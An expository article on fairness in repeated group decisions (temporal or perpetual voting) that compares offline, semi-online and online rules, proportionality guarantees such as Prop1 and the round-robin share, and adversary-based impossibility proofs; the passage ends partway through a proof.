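# Online and offline rules for fair repeated collective choice

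## Repeated decisions and what a rule knows when it decides

Fair repeated collective choice is a topic in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions. A group faces a series of decisions and picks one alternative each time. The aim is for the series as a whole to be fair to each member and to each like-minded subgroup. Researchers call the subject temporal voting or perpetual voting. What a rule can guarantee depends heavily on how much information about later decisions it can use when making an early one. Some rules need everyone's preferences for the entire series in advance, while others make each decision before anyone knows what the next one will involve.

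The standard example is a group of friends who choose a restaurant every week. If they always go to the restaurant with the most votes, a fixed majority with the same tastes decides every time. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024), 51% of voters report the same opinion in every round, so every decision follows their wishes and the other 49% can at most break ties. A minority can also decide every time if the other voters are divided. In *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026), a third of the group always wants the same pizza restaurant. The rest all hate pizza but cannot agree on another restaurant, so everyone eats pizza every week.

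Maximising everyone's total satisfaction does not solve this problem. Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2024) observe in *Temporal Elections* that with a fixed split of 51% to 49%, total satisfaction is highest only when the majority wins every round and the minority gets nothing. In a group of 100, each dinner conceded to the minority pleases 49 people instead of 51, which lowers the total by two.

A fair outcome is easy to describe when preferences stay fixed. Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*, gives the example of five friends, three of whom prefer French food and two Indian; they should eat French food 60% of the time and Indian food 40%. Fairness is harder to describe when preferences or the available alternatives change, or when successive decisions concern different topics, as they do in a club or a university department. Voters who agree today may then oppose each other next week, so there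 are no stable blocs to count. Chandak and colleagues list applications including faculty hiring, the programme of a coalition government and the mixing of outputs from several language models.

### The model

There are n voters, the same ones throughout, and T rounds; T is the horizon. Each round t offers a set of alternatives, which may differ from the set in any other round, and the rule picks exactly one winner wₜ from it. An alternative that is on offer several times can win several times. Voter i gets a utility vᵢₜ(wₜ) of zero or more from the winner of round t, and her utility for the whole series is the sum over all rounds:

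uᵢ = vᵢ₁(w₁) + vᵢ₂(w₂) + vᵢ₃(w₃) + …

The sum is a simplification because it counts a second Thai dinner in a row as much as one after a month without Thai food. The model also assumes that earlier choices don't restrict later ones. Chandak and colleagues concede that the issues in many of their applications are not completely separable, but add that when decisions come one at a time, voters can adjust their reported preferences in light of earlier decisions.

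In repeated collective choice, each round's winner affects all voters, whereas a private good benefits only the person who gets it. The older problem of dividing private goods is still a special case of this model, as Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2017) show in *Fair Public Decision Making*. Each item becomes a round with n alternatives, one per voter, where alternative i gives voter i her value for the item and everyone else zero. Choosing alternative i is then the same as giving the item to voter i. Impossibility results for items that arrive one by one therefore also apply to repeated collective choice.

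Fairness notions for individuals in this model compare what a voter gets with what she would get if she alone decided every round, and require something like one nth of that. Envy, the usual measure for private goods, is not useful here because all voters share the same outcome. Two people in the same Italian restaurant eat the same food, so neither would gain by swapping places.

Voters can express their preferences in two main ways. With numerical valuations, each voter gives every alternative a number to show how much she values it. With approval ballots, she marks the alternatives she approves, and her utility is the number of rounds whose winner she approves. An approval ballot is thus a valuation that allows only 0 and 1.

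Conitzer and colleagues, working from fair division, studied an offline problem they called public decision making, in which several issues with numerical valuations are all decided at once. They mentioned the online version, in which issues arrive one at a time, but did not study it. Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer studied that version in the same year in *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*. They aimed to maximize the product of the voters' total utilities, and their benchmark was the best product attainable if the whole series were known in advance.

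Lackner's perpetual voting introduced approval ballots three years later. A perpetual voting rule takes the current ballots and the history of earlier ballots and winners, and returns a winner for the current round. Lackner considers the lack of numerical utilities the essential difference from the work of Freeman and colleagues, because utilities make fairness over time much easier to define.

Numerical utilities also make fairness harder to guarantee when the future is unknown. A voter may value today's best alternative at 1 and next week's at 1,000, which would make a concession to her today worth almost nothing by comparison. Approval ballots limit how much any single round can be worth. More recent work, including *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026), has voters rank the alternatives instead.

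### Offline, semi-online and online rules

Hazon and colleagues distinguish three levels of information by what the winner of round t may depend on:

- **Offline rule:** the preferences in all rounds, past and future.
- **Semi-online rule:** the preferences in rounds 1 to t, and the horizon T.
- **Online rule:** the preferences in rounds 1 to t only.

Suppose two series of decisions are identical up to round t and differ afterwards. An online rule must pick the same first t winners in both, even if one series is longer than the other. A semi-online rule must do so if the two series have the same length. An offline rule can choose differently from the first round on.

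Elkind and colleagues describe an offline problem in which friends planning a two-week trip must reserve restaurants ahead, so everyone declares her preferences before departure. If 55% prefer Asian food, 25% European, 10% Oceanic and 10% South American, a fair plan for 40 meals has 22, 10, 4 and 4 of each. A committee that knows it will meet twelve times but learns each agenda only on the day needs a semi-online rule. The weekly dinner has no known end, so it needs an online rule.

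Every online rule is also a semi-online rule, and every semi-online rule is also an offline rule. So if some online rule achieves a guarantee, then some semi-online rule and some offline rule do too. If no offline rule achieves a guarantee, no semi-online or online rule does either.

An online rule's choices cannot depend on the horizon, so any requirement it meets on every possible input also holds after every round. In the words of Borodin and Lueger, such a rule decides each round "as though it were the last round". Suppose the rule runs on a series of 100 rounds and is stopped after round 37. Those 37 rounds are themselves a complete input with horizon 37, for which the rule would have picked the same 37 winners. The requirement therefore holds after round 37, and by the same reasoning after any other round.

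Offline and semi-online rules can postpone fairness. Suppose two equal groups with opposite tastes vote over ten rounds, and the first group wins the first five rounds and the second group wins the rest. The result is balanced at the end, but halfway through, the second group has won nothing. This matters more if the series might end early. Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2025), in *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores*, study local projects that burden the people who live nearby, and point out that political shifts often cut multi-year plans short. Voters may then reasonably expect fairness at every step.

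Online guarantees have to be modest in the early rounds. If n voters all want different things, only one of them can win the first round, so no rule can guarantee each of them a win by then. Guarantees for approval ballots usually allow for this by rounding down, so a voter with a claim to one nth of the rounds is owed nothing until round n.

### A two-round example and the adversary argument

The smallest case in which not knowing future ballots leads to a worse outcome has two voters and two rounds. In round 1, voter 1 approves only a and voter 2 approves only b. The rule must choose before it receives the round 2 ballots. In round 2, the voter who lost round 1 approves nothing, and the other voter approves c.

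| Winner of round 1 | Voter 1's ballot in round 2 | Voter 2's ballot in round 2 | Best the rule can still reach | Best series in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | nothing | voter 1 gets 2, voter 2 gets 0 | b, then c: one win each |
| b | nothing | c | voter 1 gets 0, voter 2 gets 2 | a, then c: one win each |

If the rule picks a, voter 2 loses her only chance to win, whereas picking b would have let voter 1 win with c in round 2. If the rule picks b, the same thing happens with the roles exchanged. If a third alternative wins round 1, either continuation leaves one voter with nothing. So every deterministic online rule has an input on which one voter wins nothing, even though some series of choices would give each voter one win. The same holds for semi-online rules, because both continuations last two rounds and knowing the number of rounds in advance does not help. An offline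 rule sees both rounds before it chooses, so it can pick that series.

The example relies on an empty ballot, and authors disagree about what such a ballot means. Borodin and Lueger exclude it, arguing that a voter who approves nothing can count as indifferent. The loser of round 1 would then be content with c, and there would be no difficulty. But a vegetarian who has to choose among three steakhouses is worse off than on an evening with a restaurant they approve of.

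A third voter makes the empty ballot unnecessary. Suppose the three voters approve a, b and c respectively in round 1, and a wins. In round 2, voters 1 and 3 approve d and voter 2 approves e. At least one of voters 2 and 3 then ends with no wins, whereas choosing b and then d would have given all three voters a win. If b or c wins round 1 instead, the same argument works with the voters relabelled. If none of a, b and c wins round 1, at least one voter still ends with no wins.

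This reasoning is called an adversary argument, and impossibility proofs for online rules generally take this form. Given any rule, an imaginary adversary presents a round, notes the winner, and designs the next round to make that winner look like a mistake. Borodin and Lueger let the adversary choose the entire input, alternatives as well as ballots. Chandak and colleagues use a version with many rounds, in which the adversary waits until the last round, finds voters who have approved no winner so far, and gives them ballots that cannot all be satisfied.

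A deterministic rule is a fixed function, so anyone can compute its first winner and write down the whole damaging input before the first vote. The argument therefore doesn't require anyone to be plotting against the group. It works because two inputs can begin the same way but require different first decisions, and an online rule has to treat them alike until they diverge.

Such a result shows that every online rule fails on some input, but that input may differ from rule to rule. In the two-voter example, a rule that opens with b succeeds on the input where a rule that opens with a fails. The result also does not show how often failures occur. If the two continuations are equally likely, either opening works half the time.

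A coin toss in round 1 achieves the same odds on any fixed continuation if the adversary must commit before the coin lands. For the public projects described above, however, Elkind and colleagues prove that every online rule, randomised or not, can do much worse than hindsight even against such an adversary. The largest number of unwelcome decisions for any one voter can exceed the best possible figure by a factor that grows at least logarithmically with n.

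An adversary argument also applies only to a specific requirement and class of inputs. The example uses a strong requirement, that every voter must get a win whenever some series of decisions gives everyone a win. A guarantee that rounds down is weaker. With two voters, a voter who approves something in only one round is entitled to half a round, which rounds down to zero, and an online rule can meet this guarantee on these inputs. Restricting the ballots can make even the strong requirement achievable online, as banning empty ballots does for two voters and two rounds.

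The worst case is sometimes realistic, however. Somebody usually sets the agenda, and Chandak and colleagues note that the order of the issues can change the result of an online rule, which gives that person a chance to manipulate it.

### Pareto optimality

A series of decisions should avoid waste as well as be fair. A series is Pareto optimal if no other series makes some voter better off without making another worse off. The unfair result in the two-voter example, where one voter wins twice and the other never wins, is Pareto optimal because the loser can only win a round if the winner loses one.

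The opposite failure, an even-handed result that wastes utility, arises when a group treats every round as a separate problem. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, two voters face the same three alternatives in every round. The first alternative gives voter 1 a utility of 3 and voter 2 nothing, the second does the reverse, and the third gives each of them 1. Within a single round, the third looks like the fair compromise, and it has the highest product of utilities (1, compared with 0 for each of the others). But after two rounds of this compromise each voter has a total utility of 2, whereas each would have 3 if they had alternated between the first two alternatives.

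A rule that tracks past rounds can detect this pattern after a while, but knowing the past does not protect it against unexpected changes in later ballots. Chandak and colleagues construct an example with seven voters and seven rounds. Voters 3 to 7 approve b throughout. Voters 1 and 2 both approve a in the first two rounds; after that, voter 1 approves only c and voter 2 only d. Two well-known proportional rules, one online and one semi-online, choose b five times and then give one round to c and one to d. Voters 3 to 7 get five wins each, and voters 1 and 2 get one each. The series a, a, b, b, b, b, b would have given voters 3 to 7 the same five wins and voters 1 and 2 two each. A single choice could satisfy both voters 1 and 2 only in the first two rounds, when nothing in the ballots indicated that they would never agree again.

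Some online rules do avoid waste. Choosing the most popular alternative in every round gives the highest possible total utility, so the resulting series is Pareto optimal, because any series that made one voter better off and none worse off would have a higher total. But this rule lets 51% of the voters win every round. An offline rule can instead pick a series that maximises some other function of the voters' final utilities, and the result is Pareto optimal for the same reason, as long as the function rises whenever any one voter gains. That guarantee no longer holds when such a rule has to decide round by round. *The Leximin Approach for a Sequence of Collective Decisions* (Kahana and Hazon, 2023) compares offline and online versions of three established rules: taking turns, maximising the product of utilities, and putting the worst-off voter first. The last two are Pareto optimal offline,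 but none of the three is Pareto optimal online.

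## Each voter's fair share when all rounds are known in advance

An offline rule has the best chance of giving each of n voters 1/n of what she would get if she made every decision herself. Sometimes, however, no series of decisions gives every voter that share.

Let bᵢₜ be the highest value that voter i gives to any alternative in round t, her peak in that round. A dictator would collect her peak every time, so voter i's proportional share is

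Propᵢ = (bᵢ₁ + bᵢ₂ + bᵢ₃ + …) / n

A series satisfies proportionality, or Prop, if uᵢ ≥ Propᵢ for every voter i. The condition compares each voter's utility only with her own valuations, so it makes no difference if one voter rates alternatives out of 10 and another out of 1,000.

Suppose Alice and Bob go out to dinner once. Alice values Italian food at 1 and Indian food at 0, and Bob has the opposite tastes. Each has a proportional share of 1/2, but whether they choose Italian or Indian, one of them gets 1 and the other gets 0. So neither choice gives both of them even a fixed positive fraction of their proportional share.

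### Three weaker requirements

Conitzer and colleagues proposed three requirements that some series can always meet. Proportionality up to one round, or Prop1, lets each voter imagine that one round had gone her way. It holds if every voter i can name a round t for which

uᵢ − vᵢₜ(wₜ) + bᵢₜ ≥ Propᵢ

Different voters may choose different rounds to change. The single dinner satisfies Prop1 wherever Alice and Bob go. But Prop1 also allows outcomes that leave a voter with nothing when something better is available. If they go out twice and eat Italian food both times, Bob gets 0, while his proportional share is 1. Changing one dinner would give him his share, so Prop1 holds.

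The round-robin share, or RRS, rules this out. It is the utility a voter is sure of if the voters take turns picking a round to decide and she picks last. Sort her peaks from highest to lowest and call them b(1), b(2), b(3) and so on. In the worst case, the others take her n − 1 best rounds before her first turn and give her nothing in any of them, which leaves her b(n). The same happens before each later turn. With p equal to T/n rounded down, this gives

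RRSᵢ = b(n) + b(2n) + … + b(pn)

Bob's RRS over two dinners is 1, so two Italian dinners violate it.

The pessimistic proportional share, or PPS, also gives the voter p rounds to decide, but assumes they are the p rounds she cares about least. It is the sum of her p lowest peaks.

Conitzer and colleagues separate these requirements with an example of two voters and eight rounds. Voter 1 gets 1 from alternative a in every round. Voter 2 gets 1 from alternative b in four of the rounds and doesn't care about the rest. Voter 2's proportional share and RRS are both 2, but her PPS is 0. If a wins every round, voter 2 gets nothing, which satisfies PPS but not RRS. It also fails Prop1, because changing one round would only bring her to 1. If b wins the four rounds she cares about and a wins the other four, both voters get 4 and the series meets every requirement.

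Prop implies both Prop1 and RRS, and RRS implies PPS. Prop implies RRS because a voter's RRS is never larger than their proportional share. If the sorted list of peaks is split into blocks of n, the proportional share is the sum of the block averages, while RRS is the sum of the lowest entries in the full blocks.

RRS also implies half of Prop1, meaning that one changed round brings every voter to at least half her proportional share. The lowest entry of one block is at least as large as the average of the next block. RRS therefore covers the averages of all blocks except the first, and b(1) covers the first. This gives

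RRSᵢ + b(1) ≥ Propᵢ

so at least one of the two terms on the left is half of Propᵢ or more. A voter who has her RRS and then also gets her way in her best round has at least as much as either term.

The argument does not establish Prop1 in full, because a voter may already have won her best round. Take two voters and eight rounds, and suppose voter 1's peaks are 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other seven. Her RRS is 4 and her proportional share is 5.5. If she wins only the first round and gets nothing from the others, she has her RRS, but one more win would bring her to 5, which is still below her proportional share.

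### Round robin

In offline round robin, voters take turns in a fixed order. On her turn, each voter picks any undecided round and chooses her favourite alternative in it. The order repeats until every round has a winner. Voters need to see all the rounds in advance because much of the benefit comes from picking the right one. An online version, in which each voter decides whichever round comes up on her turn, loses the guarantees for arbitrary valuations.

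Round robin satisfies the round robin share (RRS) guarantee. When a voter's kth turn comes, the n voters have decided at most kn − 1 rounds, so at least one of her kn best rounds is still open. Her kth pick is therefore worth at least b(kn) to her, the value of the last of those kn rounds in her ranking.

It also satisfies Prop1. By the block argument, her picks cover the averages of all blocks except possibly the first. If she lost her best round, changing its outcome covers the first block. If she won it, that win covers the first block and leaves only the second possibly uncovered, and her second-best round is valuable enough to cover that. Repeating this argument down her list shows that changing the best round she lost always brings her to her proportional share.

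The procedure is easy to run even for a large group with many rounds, but it is not Pareto optimal. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with two voters and two rounds. Each voter has a favourite option in one round, worth 1 to her and nothing to the other voter. Each round also offers a compromise worth 2/3 to both. Taking turns can select the two favourites, which gives each voter a utility of 1, while the two compromises would give each voter 4/3.

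Compromise alternatives are not the only cause. An example in *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2024) has two people dividing eight private goods, which they rank in the same order:

| | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 | g5 | g6 | g7 | g8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

In round-robin, whoever picks first gets g1, g3, g5 and g7, so person 1 can get at most 19 and person 2 at most 25. But if person 1 takes g1, g2, g7 and g8 and person 2 takes the rest, they get 20 and 26, which is more than either could get by going first.

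Prop1 also depends on valuations never being negative. Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities*, consider two voters and three rounds in which the winner of each round gets 0 and the loser gets −100. Someone loses at least twice and ends at −200 or less. Her proportional share is 0, and changing one round still leaves her at −100 at best. They instead define a voter's share as her worst possible total plus one nth of the gap between her worst and best totals. In the example this share is −300 + 150 = −150, which a voter at −200 reaches if one round changes. A variant of round robin, in which each voter on her turn picks the round with the largest gap between her best and worst alternatives, guarantees this share up to one round.

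### Leximin and maximum Nash welfare

Leximin and maximum Nash welfare avoid waste by comparing complete series. Leximin first keeps the series that give the worst-off voter the highest utility. Among those, it maximises the second-lowest utility, then the third-lowest, and so on. A Pareto improvement would always rank higher under this comparison, so the chosen series is Pareto optimal.

Leximin compares voters' utilities directly, so a voter who reports small numbers looks worse off than she is. Conitzer and colleagues therefore divide each voter's valuations by her RRS, with a small adjustment for voters whose RRS is zero, so that a utility of 1 means the same thing for everyone. Round robin produces a series that gives every voter at least 1 on this scale. Leximin makes the lowest utility as high as possible, so it also gives everyone at least 1. The scaled version thus satisfies RRS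 and half of Prop1.

Maximum Nash welfare (MNW) picks a series that maximises the product of the voters' utilities. If every series gives a product of zero, it first finds a largest set of voters who can all have positive utility and then maximises the product for them. The scale of a voter's valuations doesn't affect the choice, because multiplying one voter's valuations by ten multiplies every product by ten. MNW is Pareto optimal and satisfies Prop1.

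The proof that MNW satisfies Prop1 shows that if a voter were too far below her share, changing one round would raise the product of utilities. Suppose MNW violates Prop1 for voter i. We can rescale utilities so that Propᵢ = 1 and every other voter with positive utility has utility 1. A separate counting argument shows that voter i's utility u is also positive.

1. Voter i's peaks add up to n, and she has less than 1, so switching every round to her favourite would gain her more than n − 1.
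2. The other voters have at most n − 1 between them.
3. So in at least one round, voter i would gain at least as much from a switch as the others together currently get from that round. Call the others' amount δ.
4. Switch that round. Voter i now has at least u + δ, which is still below 1 because Prop1 fails for her.
5. The others lose at most δ in total. Their product was 1 and is now at least 1 − δ, since a given total loss hurts the product most when one voter bears all of it.

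The new product is at least (1 − δ)(u + δ) = u + δ(1 − u − δ), which is larger than the old product u when δ is positive. If δ is zero, voter i gains and nobody else loses, so the product also rises. Either way, the original series did not have the highest product.

MNW can nevertheless give a voter less than her RRS. In an example with two voters and four private goods, voter 1 values the goods at 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and voter 2 values them at 1, 1, 0 and 0. Voter 1's RRS is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. MNW gives voter 1 the last two goods, for a utility of 1, and voter 2 the first two, for a utility of 2, so the product is 2. Moving one of the first two goods to voter 1 would raise her utility to 1.9 but reduce voter 2's to 1, lowering the product to 1.9.

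For private goods, MNW always gives each person more than half her RRS. When one alternative can benefit many voters, the guarantee drops to 1/n of RRS. Conitzer and colleagues show that MNW's guarantee cannot be much better than this, using a case where voter 1 should get her way in one of n rounds. In every round, though, the alternative she dislikes is important to at least one other voter. MNW chooses that alternative each time, so voter 1 gets a fraction of her RRS on the order of (log n)/n.

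If the group can use lotteries, MNW satisfies Prop itself. We can split every round into many identical copies, each worth proportionally less. MNW satisfies Prop1 on this larger problem, and the value of the one round that Prop1 allows to change shrinks toward zero as the number of copies grows. An alternative's probability in the original round is the fraction of copies it wins. Alice and Bob would toss a fair coin, which gives each an expected utility of 1/2, although one of them still gets a dinner they didn't want.

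All the shares so far ignore how much a voter agrees with the others, so someone who always agrees with everyone still has a proportional share of only one nth. *Beyond Proportional Individual Guarantees for Binary Perpetual Voting* (Gafni and Golan, 2024) defines a share for yes-or-no decisions that takes agreement into account. A voter divides the rounds into n bundles, an adversary assigns one bundle to each voter, and each voter decides the rounds in her own bundle as she likes. The share is the number of rounds in which the voter who made the bundles is sure to get her preferred outcome. It ranges from T/n rounded down, if she disagrees with everyone in every round, to all T rounds, if there is no disagreement. Offline rules can give everyone this share in groups of up to four, but in the worst case MNW guarantees only a fraction on the order of 1/n of it.

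### The cost of computing a Pareto optimal series

Leximin and MNW are both NP-hard to compute, so neither has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. According to *On Fair and Efficient Allocations of Indivisible Public Goods* (Garg, Kulkarni and Murhekar, 2021), MNW remains NP-hard for public decisions even if all valuations are 0 or 1. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for private goods with such valuations.

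Conitzer and colleagues prove that finding any series that satisfies both PPS and Pareto optimality is NP-hard, so using a different rule to find one would not avoid the problem. The same then holds for RRS and Pareto optimality. Their proof uses n voters and n rounds. Every alternative gives either one voter slightly less than 1 or three particular voters 1/3 each. Every voter can reach exactly 1 only if the group can choose n of the available triples, repeats allowed, so that each voter belongs to exactly three of them. If such a choice exists, every series that satisfies PPS and Pareto optimality gives every voter exactly 1, and otherwise none does. An algorithm that found one of these series would therefore determine whether such a choice exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

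Private goods are easier here too, because a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve both PPS and Pareto optimality. With shared outcomes and many rounds, a group may have to choose between round robin, which is fast but not always Pareto optimal, and a Pareto optimal rule that takes too long to run.

### Missing a proportional series that exists

These rules meet their guarantees on every input, but Kahana and Hazon object that they can miss a fully proportional series when there is one. Their simplest example has two voters, one round and six alternatives:

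| | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 | c6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Product | 10 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Both voters have a peak of 5 and a proportional share of 2.5. Only c3 gives both at least that much, with utilities of (3, 3). MNW chooses c1 because its utilities, (5, 2), have a higher product. Round robin chooses c1 or c6, depending on who goes first. Prop1 and RRS do not distinguish between these outcomes. Every alternative satisfies Prop1 because changing the only round would give a voter her peak, and every alternative satisfies RRS because it is zero when there are fewer rounds than voters.

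Leximin scaled by RRS fails in the following example, though it would choose correctly in a similar case. There are two voters and two rounds. In the first round, voter 1 values c1, c2 and c3 at 5,000, 2,500 and 50, and voter 2 values them at 30, 40 and 50. In the second round, both voters value c2 at 1 and everything else at 0. Choosing c2 in both rounds gives voter 1 a total of 2,501 and voter 2 a total of 41, which is proportional for both. However, each voter's RRS is 1, because RRS counts only the second-highest peak and so ignores the high-stakes first round. The scaling therefore changes nothing, and leximin picks c3 in the first round for a total of 51 each, which leaves voter 1 with about 2% of her proportional share.

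Kahana and Hazon therefore propose a requirement called Max-Possible-Prop. For any fraction α up to 1, if some series gives every voter at least α times her proportional share, the chosen series must do so too. If a proportional series exists, the rule must return one. If half is the largest fraction of her share that every voter can be guaranteed, the rule must return a series that gives each voter at least half.

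Leximin satisfies this requirement if it divides each voter's utility by her proportional share instead of her RRS. It then maximizes the lowest of these ratios, which is the largest α the series achieves. The rule is still Pareto optimal. It is also still hard to compute, because we could tell from its result whether a proportional series exists.

With two voters, this version of leximin also satisfies RRS, and therefore half of Prop1. In round robin, the voter who goes first gets at least her proportional share and the other gets at least her RRS. Leximin maximizes the smaller of the voters' ratios of utility to proportional share, so it does at least as well on this measure as round robin in either order. Both voters' ratios are therefore at least the larger of RRS₁/Prop₁ and RRS₂/Prop₂, so each voter gets at least her own RRS.

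With three or more voters, Max-Possible-Prop is incompatible with any constant fraction of RRS or Prop1. The example below follows the pattern of Kahana and Hazon's proof. It has eleven rounds, and in each round a voter gets the value shown if her favourite wins and nothing otherwise.

| Round | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 10,000 | 9,990 |
| 2 | 999 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 to 10, each | 999 | 0 | 1 |
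| 11 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Each voter's peaks add up to 10,000, so all three have the same proportional share of about 3,333. Voter 2 must win the first round or she gets nothing. Voter 3 can then get at most 10, and only by winning every round from 2 to 10. That leaves voter 1 with the last round, which is also worth 10. Any other series would leave someone with less than 10, so Max-Possible-Prop requires this one.

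Voter 1's RRS is 2,997, so her 10 points are about 0.3% of it. Changing one round would bring her to at most 1,009 points, about 30% of her proportional share. Adding rounds and shrinking the small values can make both percentages arbitrarily small.

Max-Possible-Prop is hard to defend in this example. Suppose voter 3 wins only rounds 2 and 3, and voter 1 wins every round from round 4 on. Voter 1 then gets 7,003 points and voter 3 gets 3, and the series satisfies RRS, Prop1 and Pareto optimality. Under Max-Possible-Prop, voter 1 gets 6,993 points less so that voter 3 can get 7 more, and voter 3 still has only a tiny part of her share.

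This conflict arises only when no proportional series exists, because every proportional series satisfies RRS and Prop1. A rule that chooses a Pareto optimal proportional series when one exists and uses MNW otherwise would always satisfy Prop1 and Pareto optimality. However, checking whether a proportional series exists is computationally hard.

### Combining Pareto optimality, RRS and Prop1

None of the rules discussed by Conitzer and colleagues or by Kahana and Hazon guarantees Pareto optimality, RRS and Prop1 together:

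| Offline rule | Pareto optimal | RRS | Prop1 | Max-Possible-Prop | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | no | yes | yes | no | polynomial time |
| MNW | yes | at least 1/n | yes | no | NP-hard |
| Leximin scaled by RRS | yes | yes | at least half | no | NP-hard |
| Leximin scaled by Prop, two voters | yes | yes | at least half | yes | NP-hard |
| Leximin scaled by Prop, three or more voters | yes | no constant fraction | no constant fraction | yes | NP-hard |

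In 2017 Conitzer and colleagues asked whether any rule can always satisfy RRS, Prop1 and Pareto optimality together. One idea is to start with a round-robin series, which satisfies RRS and Prop1, and make Pareto improvements until no more are possible. The result still satisfies RRS because no voter's utility falls, but it may violate Prop1, which depends on which rounds a voter wins as well as on her total utility.

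The earlier example with eight rounds shows how this can happen. Voter 1's peaks are 4 in the first round and 1 in the others. Let voter 2's peak be 1 in every round, and let each voter get nothing when the other's favourite wins. If voter 2 goes first and happens to pick round 1, each voter wins four rounds and has a utility of 4. Prop1 holds for voter 1, since also winning the first round would bring her to 8. If voter 1 instead gets the first round and voter 2 the other seven, voter 1 still has 4 and voter 2 has 7, which is a Pareto improvement. But voter 1 can now reach only 5 by changing one round, which is less than her proportional share of 5.5. In this example, all three requirements are met if voter 1 wins the first round and two others, for utilities of 6 and 5. The difficulty is proving that such a series always exists.

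The answer is positive in some special cases. Kahana and Hazon show that leximin meets all three requirements when voters rank the alternatives and each alternative's value is the number of alternatives ranked below it. Garg and colleagues obtain all three with leximin in a related model, where a group picks k items from a list, such as books for a library, and everyone benefits from every item picked. A voter who picks last is still guaranteed the value of her best k/n items, rounded down, because she also benefits from the items others have already picked. This makes RRS large enough to imply Prop1. The argument fails when alternatives compete within a round, since another voter's choice can then deprive her of the round she values most. The question appears to be open for arbitrary valuations in that setting.

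## Why no online rule guarantees that share for arbitrary numerical preferences

Offline round robin meets both RRS and Prop1 because each voter can pick the rounds that matter most to her. An online rule must decide each round before anyone knows whether it is one of those rounds. Kahana and Hazon prove that, for arbitrary numerical valuations, no online rule guarantees either Prop1 or any constant fraction of RRS.

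Both proofs are adversary arguments with two voters and two alternatives, a and b. Voter 1 values only a and voter 2 values only b, so in every round one voter gets her peak and the other gets nothing.

### No constant fraction of RRS

No online rule can guarantee each voter at least 10% of her RRS, even over three rounds. With two voters and three rounds, a voter's RRS is her second-highest peak.

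In round 1, each voter values her own alternative at 1. Suppose a wins. The adversary then continues as follows:

| Round | Voter 1's value for a | Voter 2's value for b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 3, if a won round 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, if b won round 2 | 400 | 400 |

If a also wins round 2, the last round is worthless and voter 2 ends with a utility of 0. Her peaks are 1, 0.05 and 0, so her RRS is 0.05.

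The rule must therefore choose b in round 2, which leaves voter 1 with 1 and voter 2 with 0.05. The last round is then worth 400 to both. Voter 1's peaks are 1, 20 and 400, so her RRS is 20. Voter 2's peaks are 1, 0.05 and 400, so her RRS is 1. Only one of them can win the last round, and the other ends with only 5% of her RRS.

Choosing b in round 1 and a in round 2 would have given both voters their full RRS, whatever happened in round 3. But if b had won round 1, the adversary would have swapped the two voters' values in round 2, and the same argument would apply with the roles reversed.

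For a general fraction α, the adversary replaces 20 with 2/α, 0.05 with α/2 and 400 with 4/α². The loser of the last round then gets α/2 of her RRS, half of what the rule was meant to guarantee.

This example does not violate Prop1 if the last round is worth 400, because winning that round would bring the loser above her proportional share. Showing that no online rule guarantees Prop1 requires a longer series of rounds.

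### No guarantee of Prop1

For Prop1, Kahana and Hazon track a running surplus for each voter. With two voters who value different alternatives, it is

surplus = utility so far + highest peak among the rounds she lost − half the sum of her peaks so far

Prop1 holds after a round exactly when neither surplus is negative. An online rule that always satisfies Prop1 must keep both surpluses at zero or above after every round, because the remaining rounds might all be worth nothing to anyone, which would leave the surpluses unchanged.

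When a voter wins a round worth v to her, her surplus rises by v/2. If she loses it, her surplus falls by v/2, unless the round is worth more to her than any she has lost before.

The proof first shows that a small surplus is dangerous even if it is positive. Suppose a voter has a surplus of 0.0625, the most valuable round she has lost was worth 1, and at least three rounds remain. The adversary makes three of them worth 0.13, 0.26 and 0.52 to her.

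1. If she loses the first of these rounds, her surplus falls by 0.065 and becomes negative. She must win it, which raises her surplus to 0.1275.
2. Losing the second would cost her 0.13, so she must win that too. Her surplus rises to 0.2575.
3. Losing the third would cost her 0.26, so she must win all three.

Meanwhile, the adversary makes each of the three rounds worth more to the other voter than all the rounds before those three combined. If she has won two rounds worth 1 each and then loses three worth 10 each, her surplus is 2 + 10 − 16 = −4, which violates Prop1. The same method works whenever a voter's surplus is below one eighth of the highest peak she has lost. The required values roughly double from one round to the next, and the third must stay below that earlier peak, since otherwise losing it would also increase the amount she could gain by changing one round.

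The adversary uses this threat to control a series of paired rounds. The first round of each pair is worth 1 to both voters. The second is worth 1 to the voter who won the first and 7/8 to the voter who lost it. If the same voter wins both rounds, the other's surplus drops to 1/16 or less, and the adversary can force a violation. So the rule must let the loser of the first round win the second.

The table shows the first two pairs if a wins the first round of each:

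| After round | Winner | Voter 1's surplus | Voter 2's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 2 | b | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0.875 + 1 − 0.9375 = 0.9375 |
| 3 | a | 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 0.875 + 1 − 1.4375 = 0.4375 |
| 4 | b | 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 | 1.75 + 1 − 1.875 = 0.875 |

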